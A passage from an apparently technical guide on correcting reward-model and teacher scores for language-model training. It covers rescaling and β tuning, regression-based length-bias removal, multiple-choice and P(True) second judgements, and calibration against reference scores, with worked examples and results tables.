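If the clipping range is too narrow, the best responses end up tied with one another, and so do the worst. In reinforcement-learning software, "clipping" can apply to rewards, advantages or the ratio between new and old token probabilities, as Liu, Liu and colleagues note. Clipping the ratio limits how far the student moves in one update but doesn't change the teacher's scale.

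### Choosing β after rescaling

A β that suited the raw scores will probably be wrong after rescaling. It can be converted exactly only if the developer did nothing but multiply all scores by one number. Otherwise, it is better to adjust β to reach a chosen distance from the reference model. This distance is usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the log-ratio h(y) over the student's own responses.

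The next table shows this distance for the running example, again with a reference model that gives the four responses equal probability. The last column gives the β at which each method reaches the same distance as the raw scores.

| Scores used for margin matching | Distance at β = 1 | β for a distance of 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.15 | 1 |
| Divided by a temperature of 2 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| Standardised within the prompt | 0.29 | 1.6 |
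| Log-sigmoid with baseline 2.7 | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Quantiles among the four responses | 0.04 | 0.49 |

Wang and colleagues likewise needed a weaker penalty with transformed scores than with raw ones to move the student the same distance from the reference model. At the same penalty, the student trained on transformed scores would have stayed closer to the reference model, and the results could have been due to either the transformation or the smaller distance.

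A developer can train briefly with three to five values of β, sample a few hundred responses from each student to held-out prompts, and average h(y). The target can be the distance of an earlier run that worked well. Without such a run, the developer has to compare the quality of students at several distances. Before training, the developer can roughly predict the distance by weighting saved responses from the reference model by exp(s/β). This works only for small changes, because the distance calculated from n responses cannot exceed log n, which is 1.39 for four responses and 4.16 for 64.

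The average distance can hide large differences between prompts. With β = 1.6, standardising within each prompt moves the student by 0.15 on the running example and by 0.17 on the nearly tied prompt. With raw scores and β = 1, the student moves by less than 0.0001 on the nearly tied prompt. Recording the distance separately for prompts with small and large raw spreads shows whether much of the student's movement comes from near-ties.

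The table below lists a reasonable starting point for each use of the scores.

| Training loss or use | Suitable treatment | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on the best and worst response, or training on a sorted list | None; fit a temperature if a minimum margin selects the pairs | Clipping that creates ties |
| Margin matching with one teacher | Clip extreme scores and tune β; use the log-sigmoid if large leads are unreliable | Standardising within prompts that contain near-ties |
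| Margin matching with several teachers | Divide each teacher's scores by its own temperature or dataset-wide standard deviation | Pooling raw scores |
| Plackett-Luce distribution | Temperature scaling | Treating uncalibrated margins as probabilities |
| Squared error on single responses | Quantiles | Using the formula for Z with coarse grades |
| Small reward model trained on margins | Temperature scaling | Copying margins from a grading scale |
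| Small reward model trained on the score itself, or a fixed cutoff | A reference response for each prompt, if the references are of similar quality | Subtracting the prompt's mean |
| Reinforcement learning | Subtract the prompt's mean and divide by the batch's standard deviation, or use the log-sigmoid | Subtracting the batch's mean |

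## Removing the effect of length

A length correction can lower the rank of a response that scores highest only because it is long, which rescaling cannot do. The correction subtracts either a fixed number of points per character or an amount the developer estimates from the scores. Both methods adjust finished scores, so neither needs access to the teacher's weights. Developers who train their own teacher can also try to train it so that length doesn't affect its scores.

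### A fixed penalty per character

The simplest correction replaces the raw score with

r(y) − α·ℓ(y),

where ℓ(y) is the length of the response in characters and α is the penalty per character. With α = 0.001, C overtakes D in the running example, but on a scale ten times larger the same penalty changes no rank.

Huang and colleagues' measurements on RewardBench show this dependence on the unit. The table gives the rank correlation between score and length for five reward models, before and after a penalty of 0.001 per character.

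| Reward model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| GRM-Llama3-8B-sftreg | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| InternLM2-20B-reward | 0.37 | 0.02 |
| Starling-RM-34B | 0.41 | −0.05 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | −0.04 | −0.30 |

The scores of Eurus-RM-7B spread over hundreds of points, so a length penalty of one or two points made no difference. The penalty was almost exactly the right size for InternLM2-20B-reward. OffsetBias had no length bias to begin with, so the penalty biased its scores toward short responses.

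Huang and colleagues tried ten values of α between 0.0001 and 0.1. The usual 0.001 worked best on average, and some of the other values made accuracy collapse. Standardising each model's scores before applying the penalty raised the average gain in accuracy from 2.18 to 2.75 points. A developer can also set α to the measured slope of score against length within prompts. In the running example, that slope is 0.92 points per 1,000 characters, so α would be 0.00092.

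### Estimating the deduction from the scores

A fixed penalty charges the same for the hundredth character as for the three-thousandth, although a teacher may reward length only up to a point. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated the deduction separately at each length. If quality does not vary with length on average, as they assumed, the average score of all responses of about 1,200 characters consists of average quality plus the bonus for that length. Average quality is the same at every length, so it cancels in comparisons between responses. Call the average score at length ℓ the trend, b̂(ℓ). The corrected score is

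r(y) − b̂(ℓ(y)).

The length-adjusted score measures how much better a response is than a typical response of the same length. Suppose the trend at the four lengths in the running example is 1.5, 2.5, 3.1 and 3.8. These values are invented; real ones would come from hundreds or thousands of responses to many prompts.

| Response | Raw score | Trend at its length | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
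| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.7 | 2.5 | 0.2 |
| C | 3.4 | 3.1 | 0.3 |
| D | 3.6 | 3.8 | −0.2 |

A scores half a point above the typical 600-character response, and D scores slightly below the typical 2,400-character response. A developer who builds a DPO pair from the corrected scores would make A the preferred response and D the rejected one, which reverses the pair from the raw scores.

One can estimate the trend at a given length with a local average, which is the mean score of all responses within a distance d of that length. If d is 150, the trend at 1,200 characters is the mean score of responses between 1,050 and 1,350 characters. A small d leaves few responses to average, while a large d mixes responses that receive different bonuses for length. Huang and colleagues set d to a quarter of the average difference in length between paired responses, which they chose by intuition. They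 left a pair uncorrected if fewer than ten responses fell within the window.

Their preferred method is locally weighted regression, in a robust form known as LOWESS. It works as follows for a length of 1,200 characters.

1. Choose a bandwidth f, the share of all responses that each local fit uses. With f = 1/3 and 3,000 responses, the fit uses the 1,000 responses closest to 1,200 characters.
2. Give each of these neighbours a weight of (1 − u³)³, where u is its distance from 1,200 characters divided by the distance of the farthest neighbour. The weight is 1 at the same length, 0.67 halfway to the edge and 0 at the edge.
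3. Fit a straight line to the weighted scores. Its height at 1,200 characters is the trend there.
4. After doing this at every length, compute each response's residual e, the difference between its score and the trend, and the median size s of all residuals. Multiply each response's weight by (1 − (e/6s)²)², or by zero if its residual is larger than 6s.
5. Fit the lines again with the new weights, and repeat the reweighting a few times.

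Unlike an average, the line lets the trend rise or fall within the window. The reweighting protects the fit from outliers. A response with a residual three times the median keeps 56% of its weight, while a broken response with an extreme score gets zero weight. Standard statistical software includes the procedure, and Huang and colleagues corrected 300,000 scores in 30 seconds on a single processor.

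The method also works for a judge that compares two responses without scoring either. If the judge gives the first response a probability p of being better, the margin is log(p/(1 − p)). The method then estimates how the margin changes with the difference in length and subtracts that trend from the margin.

### How much of the trend to subtract

Some of the trend may be quality. To keep part of it, one can multiply the deduction by a strength γ:

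r(y) − γ·b̂(ℓ(y)).

With γ = 0, the responses in the running example keep their raw scores, and D scores highest. With γ = 0.5, the scores for A, B, C and D are 1.25, 1.45, 1.85 and 1.70, so C scores highest. With γ = 1, A does. The highest-scoring response changes from D to C at about γ = 0.29 and from C to A at about 0.88. The rejected response changes from A to D at about 0.70, so with γ = 0.8 a DPO pair would contain C as preferred and D as rejected. Small changes in γ near these points change the training pair, and the right value cannot be determined from the scores alone.

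Rater labels can help to choose it. On held-out pairs, one can fit

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ( (Δr − γ·Δb̂) / T ),

where Δr is the margin in raw scores and Δb̂ the difference between the two trend values. This is a logistic regression with two predictors and no intercept, and it provides the temperature T along with γ. If the raters choose long responses partly out of habit, the fitted γ will be too low.

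*Reward Bias Substitution* recommends testing a range of partial corrections when a full correction makes results worse. If some partial correction beats the uncorrected scores, the full correction was too strong, and a smaller γ solves the problem. If none does, the correction is removing real information about quality. The test requires an independent measure of quality for the responses that the corrected scores favour, such as checked answers or a different judge's verdicts.

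Correction can also shrink the margins, so β and any temperature need retuning on the corrected scores. In the running example, full-strength correction reduces the standard deviation of the scores from 0.73 to 0.29.

### The assumptions and how to test them

Removing the effect of length assumes that longer and shorter responses are equally good on average. If this holds and raters judge quality alone, they should choose the longer response about half the time, however large the difference in length. Grouping rater-labelled pairs by length difference can test this. Suppose raters choose the longer response 52% of the time when the difference is under 300 characters and 65% of the time when it is over 1,000. Full correction would then remove something that the raters value. Having them judge edited versions of the same responses can help show whether they value the content or merely the length.

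The assumption can hold for a general collection of prompts and fail for part of it. Huang and colleagues give the example of adding a request for concise answers to every prompt. Shorter responses then deserve higher scores, and a full correction would remove that difference as if it were bias.

The method also needs enough responses at every length. Very long responses may be so few that the local line is fitted mostly to much shorter ones, and a histogram of lengths shows where this happens. A cautious remedy is to apply the same deduction to all responses above a cutoff, such as the 95th percentile of length. The total number of responses matters less. When Huang and colleagues used 5% of RewardBench, about 300 responses, regression still improved accuracy by 2.4 points on average, and with 1%, about 60 responses, it improved accuracy by 1.3 points. Local averaging needed more data, gaining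 0.3 points with 5% and 1.5 points with 20%.

Finally, the correction assumes that the bonus changes gradually with length. A limit on response length breaks this assumption if the teacher gives lower scores to answers cut off mid-sentence, because scores then drop abruptly at the limit. Short refusals can cause a similar jump at short lengths. Averaging scores within narrow bands of length will reveal such jumps. It also helps to repeat the correction with half and double the bandwidth and count how many prompts get a different winner. On RewardBench, the average gain stayed between about 2.7 and 3.0 points for all bandwidths from 0.1 to 1.0, but the largest loss for any single model shrank from about 2.5 points to 1.0 as the bandwidth grew.

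### What happens to the scores

The next table shows Huang and colleagues' results for 33 reward models on RewardBench. The gains are changes in accuracy, in points, and the correlations are average absolute rank correlations between score and length.

| Correction | Average gain | Best case | Worst case | Correlation with length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.293 |
| Penalty of 0.001 per character | 2.18 | 5.97 | −1.76 | 0.209 |
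| Local averages | 2.29 | 8.34 | −2.73 | 0.039 |
| Regression | 2.93 | 9.01 | −1.03 | 0.023 |
| Penalty, then regression | 3.11 | 9.22 | −1.02 | 0.023 |

Regression beat the penalty on every measure and barely affected models with little bias. It reversed more preferences in models whose scores correlated more strongly with length. Because a local line absorbs any straight-line penalty, applying one before the regression should not change the corrected scores at all. The extra 0.18 points in the last row are therefore unexpected and may come from a detail in how the researchers combined the two steps. There is no clear reason to add a penalty to the regression.

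All the methods helped less with 46 models trained with DPO, whose log-ratios served as scores. Regression gained 1.6 points on average. The penalty gained 0.7, because log-ratios are usually so large that subtracting 0.001 per character makes little difference. Local averaging reduced the accuracy of one of these models, Qwen1.5-72B-Chat, from 71.5% to 49.9%, which is about chance. Huang and colleagues do not explain the drop, but extreme values can distort a plain average. The largest loss with regression was 3.7 points.

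Part of the gain on RewardBench may come from the benchmark's bias towards short responses. Always choosing the shorter response is right 60% of the time on this benchmark and 90% of the time on its subset of hard chat questions, so any change that makes a teacher favour short responses will tend to raise its score. The results for different correction strengths support this suspicion, since the average gain peaked at γ = 1.4, where the correction goes past neutral and the teacher prefers short responses. The largest loss for a single model was also higher there, at 3.1 points.

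AlpacaEval provides a check without this flaw. It can be used to measure gameability, the relative variation in win rate between normal, detailed and concise answers. For the eight reward models with a strong length bias, regression reduced gameability from 21–38% to 9–12%. With the penalty, it ranged from 12% to 38%, and Eurus-RM-7B did not improve. Low gameability is weak evidence of quality, though, because a teacher that ignored useful detail would achieve it too.

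A comparison with human votes is more informative. Huang and colleagues used each of the eight reward models to rank language models, then compared the results with Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. Regression improved agreement with the August 2024 ranking for six of the eight. The rank correlation for FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM rose from 0.906 to 0.951, but the correlation for BTRM-Qwen2-7B fell from 0.868 to 0.822. The penalty caused a much larger drop for InternLM2-7B-reward, from 0.905 to 0.641.

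The same regression can remove other measurable influences. Using counts of headers, lists and bold passages instead of characters raised accuracy on RewardBench by 1.9 points. Correcting for formatting and length together raised it by 2.6 points, less than correcting for length alone, possibly because the two are related.

### One trend for many prompts

Huang and colleagues estimated a single trend from the responses to all prompts. Such a trend includes differences between prompts, so subtracting it can create a length bias within each prompt. In the earlier example of three definitions and three essays, a straight line fitted to all six responses rises by 1.2 points per 1,000 characters, although longer responses score lower within each prompt. The longest essay has 1,000 characters more than the shortest and scores 1 point less. Subtracting the line widens this gap to 2.2 points.

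*Reward Bias Substitution* reports a test in which this happened. The researchers applied the regression at full strength to five reward models, using 64 responses per prompt, and measured the result on prompts they had not used to estimate the trend. On AlpacaEval, the average absolute correlation over all prompts together fell from 0.316 to 0.037, but this figure doesn't measure the correlation within prompts. The next table shows the average correlation within prompts. It also includes a method by Fein and colleagues, who averaged the difference between a reward model's hidden states for long and short responses to the same prompt. They used this average as the direction that represents length, and removed it from the hidden state before the final layer computes the score.

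| Reward model | AlpacaEval: raw | Regression | Hidden-state method | School mathematics: raw | Regression | Hidden-state method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.02 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.13 | −0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.11 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.07 | −0.14 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.13 | −0.01 |
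| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.09 | −0.23 | 0.04 | −0.02 | 0.07 | −0.01 |

Regression helped the older DeBERTa model, which had a strong length bias among responses to the same prompt. After regression, the four recent models scored shorter responses higher on AlpacaEval and longer ones higher on mathematics. Differences between prompts probably explain the reversal. Harder problems tend to need longer solutions and to receive lower scores, so scores fall with length overall, and removing this trend raises the scores of long solutions to every problem.

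The correction had a small effect on quality. The researchers had each reward model pick the best of the 64 responses with and without it. In length-controlled comparisons on AlpacaEval, the choices made with regression won 48.2% to 51.2% of the time, depending on the reward model. On mathematics, regression lowered the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's choices from 71.5% to 67.9% and changed the other models' accuracy by less than a point.

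The hidden-state method did better within prompts, but it requires the reward model's weights and may not transfer to other data. When Fein and colleagues applied it to AllenAI-Llama-8B on RewardBench 2, the overall correlation between score and length rose from 0.37 to 0.44.

A developer who has only the scores can keep the regression and give each prompt its own constant. The developer first subtracts each prompt's mean from its scores and fits the trend. They then recompute each prompt's constant as the average of its scores after subtracting the trend, and refit the trend to the scores minus these constants. They repeat these last two steps until the results settle. This is a standard statistical technique, but neither experiment tested it.

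### When longer answers are more often wrong

On mathematics problems, a model that has gone wrong often keeps writing, so long solutions deserve lower scores on average. A correction for length that ignores this will make the teacher's scores worse. Suppose correct solutions average 1,000 characters and 3 points, and incorrect ones average 2,000 characters and 1 point. A trend line through both averages falls by 2 points between them, and subtracting it gives the average correct solution and the average incorrect one the same score.

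Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, addressed this by estimating the effect of length only among solutions with the same outcome. Their teacher was a critic, a network that predicts the probability that a solution will turn out correct. Longer solutions still scored lower than shorter ones to the same problem with the same outcome (correlation −0.43), so part of the fall in scores with length was bias. The researchers divided 512 solutions with checked answers into ten groups by length and estimated each group's offset within the correct and the incorrect solutions. In the invented example, if scores fall by 0.5 points per 1,000 characters among correct solutions and among incorrect ones, subtracting only this effect leaves correct solutions 1.5 points ahead.

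Li and colleagues then converted the corrected scores into passes and fails, setting the threshold so that the share of passes equaled the share of correct solutions. They used passes and fails because a student trained on the continuous score could exploit any remaining effect of length. A pass earns the same reward however far the score is above the threshold. The passes and fails agreed with the checked answers for 93.4% of the solutions, but these were the same 512 solutions that they had used to fit the correction.

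### Keeping length out of the teacher

A post-hoc correction uses only scores and lengths, whereas training can also use the preference labels, so the reward model could in principle learn when extra length is worthwhile. But this requires training the teacher, which the developer can't do if the model is available only through a paid service.

One approach gives the reward model separate outputs for quality and length. In *ODIN* (2024), an early example, two linear layers share one language model. Training pushes one output to correlate with length and the other not to, and the developer then discards the length output. Huang and colleagues note that this brought the quality output's correlation with length to zero, as their own regression does. A related method, product of experts, trains a main model alongside a second model that captures only length, then keeps the main one. Separating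 out length does not guarantee better scores. In experiments by Bu and colleagues, a separate length output also removed useful information.

Later work applies the correction at different points. *Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) samples evenly from pairs in which the longer response won and pairs in which the shorter one did, and adds a length term to the training loss so that the model is less likely to treat length as a sign of quality. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) uses a network of about 6,400 parameters to learn a curved relation between response length and the scores of reward models with 7 and 9 billion parameters. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) describes Crome, which adds altered responses to the training data to teach the difference between real improvements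 and changes of style.

These methods sometimes remove little of the correlation between length and score. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.533 for an ordinary reward model and 0.468 for its own method, the lowest of those it compared. Post-hoc regression can bring the overall correlation close to zero, but some correlation may be legitimate, so a lower correlation does not necessarily mean better scores. Training-time methods also have a strength setting to tune. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) penalises unwanted dependence on length during training, and higher settings moved shorter responses up the ranking.

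Whichever method a developer uses to correct for length, the teacher may come to rely more on another bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* surveys 30 published methods for correcting length and other biases and finds that none reported enough evidence to rule this out. A correction that favours short responses could, for example, also favour flattering ones. In 14,375 answers by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, answers that endorsed the person were about 125 characters shorter than the others. This is only a correlation, but it is a reason to repeat the audit's comparison with raters on flattering responses after correcting for length.

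### Which tasks to correct

A single correction strength rarely suits a mixed set of prompts. For general questions and open-ended writing, regression with a constant for each prompt is a reasonable default if the audit has shown that the teacher favours long responses more than raters do. If the prompts fall into distinct types, such as code, summaries and advice, a separate trend for each type is safer, and a few hundred responses per type should be enough. *CoLD* (2025), a paper on scoring the steps of mathematical solutions, describes a method that automates part of this choice by separating a reward into quality and length and recombining them in proportions that depend on the query.

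When completeness matters, as in repair instructions or a list of drug interactions, the developer should choose γ using the judgements of raters who check the content, and expect a value below 1. When a prompt asks for a certain length, the developer should check directly whether the response complies instead of applying a general correction. For mathematics and other tasks with checkable answers, the developer should estimate the effect of length by comparing responses with the same outcome.

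It is better not to correct the scores for length if the teacher favours long responses no more than careful raters do. If the teacher penalises verbosity too much, regression can offset the penalty, but only if the data contain enough very verbose responses to reveal it. Correction is also not worth the trouble when the responses to a prompt are about equally long. At 0.92 points per 1,000 characters, a difference of 100 characters changes the score by 0.09 points, less than half of D's narrow lead over C.

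## Correcting scores with a second judgement

Suppose a teacher gives the same score to two 1,200-character responses, one correct and one wrong. Rescaling and length correction would leave them tied, because both methods compute the new score using only the old score and the length. To separate the two responses, a developer needs new information, which a second judgement of the same responses can provide.

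Average log-likelihood often needs correcting with a second judgement because common wording raises it. A misconception stated in stock phrases can score higher than a correct answer stated in unusual words, and if the two are equally long, neither correction will reverse their order.

### Turning the responses into a multiple-choice question

In Preference-Aligned Distillation (PAD), Gu and colleagues get the second judgement from the same teacher. The student writes four responses to a prompt, and the teacher's average log-likelihood gives each one its first score. A program then assigns the responses at random to the letters A to D and shows the teacher the prompt with all four options. The teacher doesn't have to write an answer. The developer reads the probability that it assigns to each letter as the next token, and this is the selection probability p_sel(y) of the response behind that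 letter. The corrected score is

(1 − α)·r(y) + α·log p_sel(y),

where r(y) is the average log-likelihood and α, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the selection. Gu and colleagues set α to 0.8.

They chose this method because earlier studies had found that selection probabilities reflect quality better than the likelihood of a whole text does. Selection probabilities probably do better because the teacher predicts only a letter, so common phrasing in a response doesn't directly raise its score. The teacher usually gives some probability to tokens other than the four letters. Rescaling the four letters' probabilities to sum to one adds the same constant to every corrected score, so it doesn't affect the margins.

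Take an invented case in which a familiar but wrong answer has an average log-likelihood of −0.60 and a correct, oddly worded one has −0.75. The teacher selects the familiar answer with a probability of 0.10 and the correct one with a probability of 0.60. The other two responses share the remaining 0.30. The corrected scores are

familiar: 0.2 × (−0.60) + 0.8 × log 0.10 = −0.12 − 1.84 = −1.96,

correct: 0.2 × (−0.75) + 0.8 × log 0.60 = −0.15 − 0.41 = −0.56.

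The familiar answer led by 0.15 before the correction, and the correct answer leads by 1.40 after it. The next table shows the effect of other values of α. Its last two columns give the preference probability computed from the margin itself and from the margin multiplied by 10. PAD also multiplies by 10 before computing ranking probabilities.

| α | Lead of the correct answer | Preference for it, multiplier 1 | Preference for it, multiplier 10 |
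|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.15 | 46% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.04 | 51% | 61% |
| 0.5 | 0.82 | 69% | 99.97% |
| 0.8 | 1.40 | 80% | 99.9999% |

The order already reverses at α = 0.08, because the two parts of the score have different units. Here the average log-likelihoods differ by 0.15 and the logarithms of the selection probabilities by 1.79. With α = 0.8, the likelihood reduces the correct answer's lead by only 0.03. It could decide the order only if the two selection probabilities were within about 4% of each other. A weight of 0.2 on the likelihood therefore gives it much less than a fifth of the influence. Gu and colleagues note that setting α to 1 removes the need to compute the likelihoods.

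### How the correction sharpens preferences

The correction adds information about quality, but it also changes the scale of the scores. Before the correction, the multiplier of 10 turned the familiar answer's lead of 0.15 into an 82% preference for that answer. After it, the odds in favour of the correct answer are about 1.2 million to one, although the teacher was only six times as likely to select it as the familiar one.

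The formula shows where these odds come from. With a multiplier of β, the odds of ranking response 2 above response 1 are

(p_sel(y₂) / p_sel(y₁))^(αβ) · exp(β(1 − α)(r(y₂) − r(y₁))).

PAD's settings make the exponent αβ equal to 8. Six to the eighth power is about 1.7 million, and the likelihood term reduces this to 1.2 million. When the likelihoods are equal, selection probabilities of 0.30 and 0.27 still give a graded preference of 70%, but a response that the teacher is twice as likely to select gets odds of 256 to one. For many pairs, the student therefore learns something close to a win-or-loss label, which PAD was meant to improve on.

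A developer who wants the new information without the sharper preferences can lower the multiplier. A value of 1.07 would keep the preference in the invented case at 82%, but now in favour of the correct answer. A value of 1/α, here 1.25, makes the exponent 1, so the selection odds are used unchanged. If labelled pairs are available, fitting a temperature to the corrected margins is better.

Gu and colleagues tried multipliers of 1, 2, 5, 8 and 10 and chose 10. If an experiment uses the same multiplier with and without the correction, any difference between the students could come from the better order or from the stronger signal. To separate the two, the developer has to tune the multiplier for each version.

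### Distortions from the options

A teacher may favour an option's letter or position regardless of the response it labels. Assigning responses to options at random keeps this bias from favouring the same response every time, but each prompt's target still contains the error, and the exponent of 8 magnifies it. If a teacher is twice as likely to select option A as an equally good option B, the target favours A by 256 to one when the odds should be even.

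To reduce this error, the developer can ask the question four times, moving every response along by one letter each time so that each response appears once at each letter. If a letter multiplies the odds of selection by the same factor for every response, averaging the logarithms of the four selection probabilities cancels that factor exactly, while averaging the probabilities themselves does not. The method only partly corrects the error if the letter affects some responses more than others, for example when the teacher is unsure.

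Near-duplicates can also distort the scores by splitting what a single response would have received. Suppose a teacher chooses between a good response and a weak one and gives them 0.90 and 0.10, a log margin of 2.20. If the student had written the good response three times in slightly different words, the three versions might share the 0.90 equally. Each would then lead the weak response by only 1.10, even though none of them is worse than the original. Removing near-duplicates before asking the teacher to choose avoids this.

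Selection probabilities are also relative to the other responses in the set. One of four poor responses can get a probability of 0.90, so these probabilities don't work with a fixed cutoff. When the teacher is almost certain of the winner, the other responses get tiny probabilities. Two of them with probabilities of 0.010 and 0.002 differ by 1.6 in natural log, a gap that may not reflect a real difference in quality.

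### Asking about each response separately

A method known as P(True), which Gu and colleagues credit to Kadavath and colleagues (2022), scores each response separately, so responses don't compete for probability. The developer shows the teacher one response, asks whether it is correct, and uses the probability of "yes" as the score. All four responses can therefore score low, the teacher has no option letters to favour, and a duplicate doesn't lower the original's score. The method needs one query per response instead of one per prompt.

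Asking whether a response is correct works better for a calculation than for a cover letter, where "correct" has no clear meaning. The probabilities can also bunch near 0 or 1, as they did for the judges tested by Girrbach and colleagues. Taking logarithms makes the bunching worse near 1, where the logarithms of 0.99 and 0.95 differ by only 0.04. Log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), separate the same two responses by 1.65 and spread out both ends of the scale equally.

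In a variant, the teacher answers the yes-or-no question with all the candidate responses in view. This makes the judgement comparative again, so the order of the responses and any duplicates may influence it.

Gu and colleagues compared the three methods on about 2,500 pairs that people had ranked. Multiple choice agreed with people most often, slightly ahead of the variant and further ahead of plain P(True). With Gemma-2-9B as the teacher, multiple choice favoured the longer response 65% of the time, P(True) 52% and the variant 76%. The paper's description of multiple choice as relatively free of length bias therefore holds only in comparison with the variant. It isn't clear which method was closest to the right level without knowing how often the human raters favoured the longer response. A second judgement can evidently introduce a new dependence on length, so the length checks need repeating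 on the combined scores.

### Anchoring one grade to another

In Zhou and colleagues' method, the teacher first writes its own answer to the prompt and explains why the rejected response is worse. It then makes a minimal edit to the rejected response and grades the edited version, with the original's grade out of 10 as an anchor. The developer includes this whole exchange in the grading request.

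The anchor helps because the two versions are nearly identical. When the same teacher graded them without the earlier grade and the explanation, it often gave ties or very small margins. An error in the anchor does not necessarily change the margin. Suppose a response deserves a 5 but received a 4, and the teacher adds 4 grades for the edit. The edited version gets an 8 instead of a 9, but the margin is still 4.

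Score margins can understate improvements near the top of the scale. An edit to a response graded 8 can add at most 2 points, however much it improves the response. In their main setting, Zhou and colleagues kept only edited pairs with a margin above 3, which excluded improvements to responses that were already good. The filter also tends to keep pairs in which the teacher overrated its own edit. The final training set still includes the original pairs, which can have smaller margins.

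The same teacher diagnoses the fault, corrects it and grades the correction. If it mistakes a true statement for an error, it will explain the supposed error, replace the statement with a false one and probably raise the grade. The conversation also presents the new version as an improvement, which could raise the grade by itself. A developer can test for this by replacing the edited version with one containing a pointless or harmful change and leaving the rest of the conversation unchanged. If the grade still rises, the teacher is at least partly grading the description of the edit.

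Existing human labels catch some of these errors. In one of their two settings, Zhou and colleagues kept only the pairs where the teacher's choice matched a label in the dataset. This removes pairs that the teacher ranked wrongly at the start, but the labels don't cover the edited response or the size of its margin.

### Pulling the teacher towards reference scores

The next correction uses a second judgement from outside the teacher. In *PreserveReward*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model for image editing that scores, from 0 to 25, how well an edited picture preserves everything the instruction didn't ask to change. The student receives the original and edited pictures. Its two teachers' weights are running averages of the student's. One teacher receives matching close-ups from both pictures, and the other receives the close-ups and the full pictures.

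Each teacher assigns a probability q(s) to every possible score s. Every training example also has a reference score y, taken from one of two existing datasets. The teacher's expected error is

E(q) = Σₛ q(s) · ((s − y)/25)².

Li and colleagues allow an error of up to 0.01, which corresponds to a typical distance of 2.5 points from the reference. If a teacher stays within this budget, they leave its probabilities alone. Otherwise, they replace them with the closest distribution (by KL divergence) that meets the budget. The solution has the form

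q\*(s) ∝ q(s) · exp(−λ((s − y)/25)²),

which shrinks each probability more the further its score is from the reference. A one-dimensional search finds the λ at which the error is exactly 0.01.

Suppose a teacher assigns 70% probability to a score of 20 and 30% to 15, and the reference score is 15. A score of 20 has an error of 0.04, so the expected error is 0.7 × 0.04 = 0.028. To lower this to 0.01, the correction reduces the probability of 20 to 25% and raises that of 15 to 75%. The average score falls from 18.5 to 16.25. The student can still learn that 20 was a plausible score, which it could not learn from the reference alone.

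The correction does not change a small error that is always in the same direction. For example, a teacher that always puts all its probability on a score 2 points above the reference has an error of 0.0064, which is within the budget. A smaller budget would catch this error but would preserve less of the teacher's own judgement.

The correction also assumes that the reference score is correct. If a close-up shows that the edit changed the pattern on a cat's fur, but the reference score doesn't reflect this, the correction moves the better-informed teacher's score towards a less accurate one. The correction doesn't change what the student learns from the teachers' probabilities for the words of the explanation before the score, so Li and colleagues use a separate check for that part. In each batch, they calculate which teacher's update would most reduce the student's error against the reference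 scores, and they use neither teacher if both updates would increase it.

The formula isn't specific to pictures. A language model that grades text from 1 to 10 could use it with 9 in place of 25, if its grade probabilities are available. But if every training example has a reliable reference score, the developer can train the student directly on the references. Including the teacher is then useful only for what the references lack, such as the teacher's uncertainty or sensitivity to detail.

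### When references exist only for other prompts

More often, reliable scores exist for some kinds of prompt but not for the ones that matter. A developer may have a set of checked answers for school mathematics but want a student that handles engineering questions. Hu, Zhang and Simchi-Levi studied this case theoretically in *Iterative Calibration and Learning* (2026). Their method corrects a teacher on source prompts, where a verifier can score any complete answer from 0 to 1, and then uses the corrected teacher to train the student on target prompts, where no rewards are available.

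Each round begins with a comparison between two tokens.

1. The original teacher writes an answer to a source prompt. The algorithm cuts it off at a random position and keeps the teacher's next token as one candidate. The student supplies the other.
2. A frozen pretrained model picks one of the two, in proportion to the probabilities it gives them, and completes the answer. The verifier scores the result R.
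3. The algorithm keeps the trial with probability exp((R − 1)/λ) and otherwise discards it. If it keeps the trial, it makes the picked token more probable, relative to the other, in a separate, adjustable copy of the teacher.
4. The student writes answers to target prompts, and its parameters move so as to bring its probabilities closer to those of the adjusted teacher.

The setting λ plays the same role as β in margin matching. With λ = 0.5, the algorithm keeps every trial that ends in a correct answer and 14% of those that end in a wrong one. Suppose the pretrained model assigns two tokens equal probability, and that 80% of answers are correct after the first token and 40% after the second. The algorithm then keeps 83% of the trials with the first token and 48% of those with the second. The first token therefore appears in 63% of the kept trials, and the adjusted teacher learns this proportion.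 In general, the proportions match those of the model that best balances reward against distance from the pretrained model.

Hu and colleagues describe the teacher by a list of parameters applied to known features of the text. For the transfer to target prompts, they assume that one setting of these parameters is optimal for both source and target prompts, and that the source comparisons vary enough to determine every parameter. Under these conditions, they prove that the student approaches the best model in its class. If the best setting differs between the two kinds of prompt, the guarantee includes an extra error term that depends on the difference.

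The method can correct an error on the target prompts only if the error also appears on the source prompts. If a teacher favours confident wording in both mathematics and engineering, checked mathematics answers may correct that bias in both subjects, but they contain no evidence about a wrong value for the strength of steel. The same limitation applies to simpler corrections, such as a temperature or a value of α fitted on one kind of prompt and used on another. A hundred labelled pairs from the target prompts would be too few to fit a good correction, but they could reveal a large failure.

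The algorithm itself is not yet practical for ordinary use. Each round also tests a student with randomly drawn parameters and keeps that student if it does better than the updated one. A language model with billions of randomly drawn parameters would almost certainly produce nonsense.

### Guarding against the worst of several reward models

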